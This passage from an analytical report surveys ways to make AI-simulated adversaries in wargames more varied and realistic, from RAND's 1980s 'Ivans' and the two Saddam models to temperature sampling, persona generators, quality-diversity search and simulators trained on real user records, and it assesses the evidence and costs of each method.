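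A direct test would give one model the same briefing about a real leader's decision in two sets of runs. In one set, the model would estimate the probability of each possible move, and in the other it would play the leader many times. Researchers would then compare the probabilities from both sets with what leaders did, over enough decisions to average out luck. They would also need to count moves that appeared only in the role-play, since a fixed list of moves would hide role-play's main advantage. The decisions would have to be more recent than the model's training data. In Douven's study, the large commercial models' average forecast was clearly better than that of small models on the original questions, but most of this lead disappeared on events that no model could have read about.

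## Ways to make simulated adversaries more varied, and how they tested

A planner who doubts a single simulated rival can simulate several with different outlooks. The research organisation RAND tried this in the 1980s with an automated wargame in which programs could make decisions for both the Soviet Union and the United States. Language models have made this much cheaper, and researchers now have several ways to vary the simulated rivals. But more variety doesn't necessarily make them more like the real one, and few of the trials checked whether it did.

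### RAND's Ivans and Sams

Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) write in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* that RAND wanted programs to play the national leaders in wargames because there were too few specialists to play the Soviet side, and because nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a war with the United States, since there had never been one. RAND therefore planned several versions of each side, called "Ivans" and "Sams", so that specialists wouldn't have to agree on a single best guess.

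To create an Ivan, an analyst first wrote a short essay on its view of the world, its aims and its temperament, then filled in a checklist. *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents* (Kahan, Schwabe and Davis, 1985) lists the entries, which include willingness to use nuclear weapons, appetite for risk, flexibility and beliefs about the opponent. Some entries had a priority because they could conflict. For example, a leader might be committed to defending a territory with nuclear weapons but opposed to using them first. The higher-priority entry determined which war plans the program tried first.

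The analyst then turned this picture into many if-then rules. Under one rule, an Ivan treated NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war in Europe. Before acting, the program projected how its plan would turn out. An Ivan that preferred small steps might try for a quick conventional victory over American forces in Iran. If its projections showed the attack failing, it would probably settle for partial gains and stop, whereas another Ivan might widen the war.

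Each Ivan also had its own, possibly wrong, picture of the United States. A language model that plays both sides may leave out such errors because its picture of the planner is too accurate. Kulick and Davis, in *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*, give an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's military believed, partly because of mirror-imaging, that American forces would not seriously consider attacking through the western desert, and the American commander knew the Iraqis believed this. A simulated Iraq with the American planners' knowledge would have guarded the desert.

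The Ivans and Sams still reasoned through the same steps, from assessing the situation to testing a war plan, and the same American team wrote the rules for both sides. Kahan and colleagues wanted specialists to describe each leadership and correct the resulting checklist, but they based the first versions on published writings instead. An assumption shared by the team could therefore end up in every Ivan. A critic could find the rule that contained it, but finding such an assumption in a language model's weights is much harder.

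RAND could not compare the programs with real decisions in a superpower war, so Davis and colleagues proposed judging them mainly by whether they usually played as well as experienced human teams and helped analysts think clearly. Kahan and colleagues did not claim that the programs could predict reliably, even with the right temperament. They suggested giving a specialist a checklist, asking what sort of leadership it described, and comparing the answer with the original description. This would test whether the checklist conveyed the description accurately, but not whether the description fit the actual Soviet leadership.

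Paul Davis, who directed the project, still saw "enormous, even revolutionary, potential" in the simulated Soviet leaders when he wrote *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989). By 2002 he had concluded that the Ivans and Sams had cost far too much for the insight they produced. The system had grown to a million lines of code and overwhelmed most people who tried to use it. Hardly anyone outside RAND ran all of it, and users typically preferred human teams to the simulated leaders. Support fell away when the Cold War ended. The combat simulation survived, but the simulated leaders did not.

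### Two Saddams

RAND kept the idea of alternative leaders but dropped most of the computing. In 1990, Davis and a colleague, John Arquilla, began describing possible versions of Iraqi president Saddam Hussein simply enough to show officials on slides. One version, which matched the intelligence agencies' best estimate, was a pragmatic leader who needed money and had become cautious after earlier trouble. The other was a grandiose risk-taker who despised American willpower. Davis and Arquilla took Saddam's more bitter speeches seriously and based this version partly on them.

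In July 1990, officials from several agencies played a game, based on an early version of the second description, in which Saddam threatened Kuwait. For two hours they repeated that he was bluffing and would never invade. Then they worked through what they would do if he did, and a few weeks later he invaded. According to Kulick and Davis, one player, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first person in the crisis to conclude that an invasion was coming. Kulick and Davis blame the official view on Americans projecting their own prudence onto Saddam.

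None of the newer methods has had a comparable success with a real foreign leader. But that earlier success is a single case, reported by one of the game's designers, and there is no record of how many alternative leaders led officials to prepare for things that never happened. RAND also did most of its work on the two Saddams after the invasion, when it was easier to see which traits mattered. A later analysis of North Korea interested officials but didn't persuade them.

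The second model of Saddam was useful even before anyone knew it was the more accurate one, because it led officials to prepare for an invasion they considered impossible. *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (Davis, 2016) similarly argues that alternative models encourage planners to hedge. Kulick and Davis warn that this benefit disappears if planners pick the version they find most convincing and discard the others.

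### Drawing more answers from one model

The cheapest way to vary a language model's answers is to raise its temperature setting. If the model gives option i a probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum covers all the options. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together but never change their order.

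Suppose a simulated rival lets the convoy pass with probability 99.4% and sends gunboats with probability 0.1%. It also has 50 absurd moves, such as declaring war on a neutral country, each with probability 0.01%. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of gunboats to 2.1%, but it also increases the combined probability of the absurd moves from 0.5% to about 33%. A real model applies temperature to each word rather than to whole moves, so the numbers would differ. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also describes raising the temperature as a way to gain variation by sacrificing other qualities, and Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off with GPT-4.

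Verbalized sampling, a technique from 2025, gets more varied answers by asking the model for several at once, with a probability for each. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer familiar text, so the model learns to give its most typical answer when asked for only one. When asked for a whole distribution, it can also include answers that it would rarely give alone.

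It isn't clear that the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for many answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers to simple questions that each model covered when it could give up to 100 answers.

| Model and prompt format | Answers only | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, the study's own format | 92.4 | 93.8 |
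| Llama 8B, format from the original proposal | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, the study's own format | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, format from the original proposal | 76.3 | 77.6 |

For GPT-4o, the prompt's format mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Both models are old, but asking for a long list is still worth trying, and the exact wording deserves some care.

People can list the possible answers to these questions in advance, but nobody has a complete list of what a president might do. A model asked for 20 responses to the convoy may well include gunboats, which helps a planner who prepares for the worst response on the list. It helps less if the planner compares averages, because the probability the model gives gunboats still comes from the same prior.

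A list of single moves also adds little variety to a long game. A simulated president could open with a protest, a radio warning or a speech and then follow the same cautious strategy for the next ten turns. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), which simulates health conversations between parents and teenagers, makes this criticism of verbalized sampling. Its own method varies the situation and the characters' behaviour as well as their replies.

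### Profiles and populations

A planner can write a detailed profile of the rival leader, as NSI recommended after its Arctic game. In tests so far, profiles had little visible effect on GPT-5.2's reckless premier or on the accuracy of digital twins. Instructions can also have too much effect. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which hand-written directions made simulated users behave in exaggerated ways that varied with the model. None of these trials compared a profiled leader's simulated decisions with the real leader's later ones.

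Profiles written by hand have the same weakness as the first Ivans, because they can only be as varied as their author can imagine. An American analyst in early 1973 might have written five different profiles of Sadat without including one in which he would start a war he expected to lose.

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, handed this job to a program. They argue that when people test a system for weaknesses, the simulated population should span the whole range of possible people, including rare ones, instead of matching the averages. Their method has four steps:

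1. A language model expands a short description, such as the customers of a delivery app, into a questionnaire with two or three traits on which people might differ.
2. The generator gives each of 25 people a position on those traits, then writes a fuller description of each person.
3. Another language model plays each person and answers the questionnaire.
4. A program scores how widely the answers spread, and a language model rewrites the generator's code to improve the scores.

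After 500 rounds of step 4, the researchers tested the best generators on ten new questionnaires. One of their six measures estimates how much of the range of possible answers the 25 people reached. This resembles coverage as defined earlier, but it counts possible answers instead of moves a real adversary made.

| Source of the 25 people | Share of possible answers reached |
|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 82% |
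| Dataset based on US population statistics | 73% |
| Generator that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity | 65% |
| Generator that invents life histories | 49% |

The code found by search scored higher than code a strong model wrote when asked for diversity, so the search added something that a good prompt didn't. These scores alone don't measure whether the extra people were realistic, since a population of impossible people could also score well. Paglieri and colleagues also report that their populations matched the distribution of real human traits better than populations designed to match it. That is better evidence of realism, though it concerns what people say on questionnaires.

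The first step is the weak point for a simulated adversary, because the model can only vary people along traits that somebody has named. If the questionnaire about foreign leaders asks about risk and economic priorities but leaves out the fear of humiliation, the 25 presidents may vary widely and still not include the one who sends gunboats. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a user who has covered the full range can later resample it to match any known population, but a planner dealing with a single president doesn't know the right proportions.

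### Keeping the best move of each kind

A program that searches only for the most damaging attack tends to find one kind and repeat it, as the attackers trained by reinforcement learning did. Quality-diversity search prevents this by keeping the best example of each kind. The designer uses a few chosen features to divide the possible moves into cells. A model proposes moves, and a program places each in its cell. A new move replaces the one already in the cell only if it scores higher. The surviving moves become starting points for new proposals.

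Suppose the planner sorts the rival's moves by whether they are open or secret and whether they use force, then keeps the best move of each kind. It might keep gunboats as the best open move with force, a mine in the channel as the best secret move with force, and a bribe to the harbour pilot as the best secret move without force. The bribe stays even if gunboats do more damage. Paglieri and colleagues used a related rule in their search, keeping the best generator on each of the six measures in each of ten separate populations.

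If the score rewards damage to the plan, the search finds the most damaging move in each cell, however unlikely. If it rewards realism, somebody has to judge what is realistic. A language model judge would reintroduce its own prior and might reject the gunboats as out of character.

In *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a varied set of opponents for MicroRTS, a small war game in which players gather resources, build units and attack. They described each strategy by six features, including how many workers gather resources, when to build a barracks and whether to attack or defend. A language model proposed strategies, and a program removed duplicates. The researchers then had the strategies play each other and trained a network to predict the winner of any pairing. During a new game, a language model repeatedly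 identified the opponent's strategy from its moves and looked up the best counter.

The method improved performance over the researchers' baselines by 85% and worked against strategies that had not appeared in training. But the opponents were other programs playing a game whose possibilities fit reasonably well into six features. The choices open to a president don't fit that well, and a planner who had to assign the president to the nearest cell might mistake a new strategy for a familiar one.

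In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II against a league of opponents that included older versions of itself and programs trained to exploit its weaknesses. Such training can still leave gaps, as it did for the Go program KataGo after nine rounds against successive attackers. Training with varied partners and kitchens helped a program play with real people in the cooking game Overcooked, but those people, unlike adversaries, wanted the program to succeed.

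### Training on records of real people

The methods described so far try to get more varied behaviour from a model without changing its weights. Researchers can also train the model on records of how real people behave. Two projects from autumn 2026 did this to simulate ordinary users, and both compared the results with human behaviour.

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, simulated people asking a search system a series of questions. A strong model playing the user wrote long, polite requests that averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. To measure realism, the researchers trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

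They then tried to fix the simulator with better prompts. They wrote a short instruction by hand, let a program revise the prompt repeatedly, and supplied examples of real messages. None of these brought the classifier's score much below 0.85.

Training worked much better. The researchers first trained a small open model on real users' messages. Then they had it write several versions of each new message, kept the ones the classifier rated most human, and trained it further on those. They repeated this for four rounds, updating the classifier each time. The score fell to about 0.45, mostly because of the initial training on real messages.

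The difference changed the simulation's estimates of how well the search system worked. On a difficult set of 116 questions, real users' queries usually turned up nothing useful, scoring only 0.016 for result quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each simulated user overestimated that score.

| Simulated user | Overestimate |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.136 |
| Prompt asking for short messages | 0.087 |
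| Trained on real messages | 0.014 |

When real users found nothing relevant, the default simulated user still found something 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained one. A developer relying on the default would have missed most of these failures. Shortening the messages removed only part of the error. Similarly, a model playing a president may learn to sound blunt but still choose the moves an assistant would.

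The evidence has limits. On an easier set of 41 questions, none of the simulated users was detectably biased. The organisers of a research competition wrote the "real" messages, which may differ from those of everyday users. When three judges tried to tell the trained simulator from a real user, they were right in only 4 to 11 of 30 trials. Guessing would give about 15, so a judge who was right only four times probably noticed a difference and mistook the simulated user for the real one. This weakens Zerhoudi and colleagues' claim that people couldn't tell the two apart.

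Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, for a wider range of conversations. They first taught it to predict what users say next, then to write a private reason before each message, using data in which people had given their own reasons. Finally, they trained it to show 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as hiding what one wants, changing requirements midway and not answering a clarifying question. They rewarded it for showing a habit naturally and at a suitable moment, and penalised it for announcing the habit.

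In a comparison with records of real users, MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. The gap was widest in how users release information and pace a conversation. The leading models already matched users' fixed traits almost perfectly, which suggests that a planner can't judge a simulated president by the accuracy of its biography.

Phan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 as a customer-service agent on τ-bench. Its success rate was 82.4 to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when real people did. With simulators trained for the purpose, its success rate was within about 10 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2 with real customers. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

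They then trained agents in conversation with MIMESIS or with GPT-5.5 and tested them with nine other simulated users. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for the agents trained with GPT-5.5. This suggests that training with a less cooperative simulated user prepares agents better, but no people took part in the test.

These are the best results in favour of realism, and they come from a setting that suits the method, because real users leave plenty of records and their habits recur. Playing somebody unusual is a different skill. On a set of role-playing tasks, training raised the score of the small model behind MIMESIS from 44.8 to 61.1, but Claude Opus 5 scored 64.6 without that training.

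Computer security may be the most promising place to train a simulated adversary this way, because defenders have many records of intrusions, although only of those someone noticed. A single president leaves too few decisions to train on. Developers could pool the records of many leaders, but the model would then learn what leaders usually do. That would be better than simulating what an assistant would do, but the model might still fail to predict a leader who breaks with the past.

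### Panels of different models

A planner can also have several companies' models play the rival. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* argues that no single model is best at producing varied answers, and trains a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. It tested how varied the answers were, but didn't test simulated adversaries. The error correlations reported earlier suggest that a panel of models will have fewer independent opinions than members, but one dissenting member may be enough.

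How the planner uses the dissent matters a great deal. Suppose model A gives gunboats a probability of 0.001, model B gives them 0.15, and each plays the president half the time. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier convoy example, where flying the supplies is always worth 4.

| Simulated president | Probability of gunboats | Average for the unescorted convoy | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
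| Model A | 0.001 | 9.94 | Convoy |
| Model B | 0.15 | 1.00 | Air |
| Both, pooled | 0.0755 | 5.47 | Convoy |

Pooling the runs hides the warning from model B. The planner should test the plan against each model separately and find out why the results differ. RAND wanted officials to use the two Saddams the same way.

Model B could be wrong, just as Claude's reckless premier may have been less realistic than GPT-5.2's. A panel shows the planner that the prediction depends on the choice of model, but the planner needs evidence about the rival to decide which model to believe.

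### Experts in the adversary's seat

Most users of RAND's system wanted people to play the leaders, and Davis came to agree with them. He writes that human wargames have consistently proved superior to extensive simulation, except for tasks like adding up supplies, because people can quickly bring in whatever knowledge a new situation needs. This is his opinion as an experienced designer, and he gives no scores to support it.

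But the officials who played the Kuwait game were experienced too, and they spent two hours agreeing that there would be no invasion before the game required them to consider one. An expert playing the adversary therefore needs a brief that allows for an unexpected rival, or the game may only repeat the official view in words that sound more like the adversary's. Specialists can also fall back on a stereotype, as the former Communists did in Kent's story.

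Experts could edit a model's work instead of playing every turn. Davis and colleagues designed the Ivans for this, expecting analysts to overrule some decisions and laugh at others. An editor could delete moves that the rival's navy can't carry out, correct false claims about treaties, and add moves that the model left out. Adding moves is the most valuable of these tasks and probably the hardest, since a fluent list of 20 moves looks complete. It would be sensible for experts to write their own list before seeing the model's.

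Lin and colleagues' network test gives this division of labour some experimental support, because hints were enough for their AI agent to find weaknesses it had missed. An expert on the rival could supply similar hints. But the network's weaknesses were real and anyone could check them, whereas an expert's hint about a president can be wrong and the model will follow it just as readily.

### Faults, evidence and costs

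None of these methods stops leakage, so the operator still has to hide the plan from whoever plays the adversary, whether that is a model or a human expert. The table shows which of the other two faults each method might reduce. It separates evidence about real behaviour from evidence about variety or play against programs.

| Method | Fault it might reduce | Evidence from real behaviour | Evidence from variety or programs | Cost |
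|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative leaders written by analysts | Projection and infidelity | One success, over Kuwait in 1990, reported by a designer | None measured | Very high as full programs, days or weeks on paper |
| Higher temperature | Infidelity, if the portrayal is too uniform | GPT-4 wrote nonsense before matching people's variety | More variation, lower quality | Almost none, apart from reading more nonsense |
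| Asking for many answers | Infidelity, if moves are missing | None for adversaries | Good coverage of simple questions; probabilities add little | Almost none |
| Detailed profiles | Infidelity from ignorance | Small gains for digital twins | Little visible effect on GPT-5.2's premier | An expert's time |
| Generated personas | Infidelity, if the portrayal is too uniform | Closer match to the spread of human traits | Wider range than other generators | A long search once, then little |
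| Quality-diversity search and varied opponents | Infidelity, if moves are missing | Better cooking with 73 people | Better play against game programs | Many simulated games and a good choice of features |
| Training on real records | Projection from training habits, and infidelity | Closer match to real users; fewer hidden search failures | Agents did better with unfamiliar simulated users | Many records of the party being simulated |
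| Panel of different models | Projection | None for adversaries | Different play in simulated nuclear crises | Access to more models, and a separate analysis of each |
| Human players or editors | Projection and infidelity | Hints led an AI agent to real network weaknesses | None measured | Scarce specialists, and few games |
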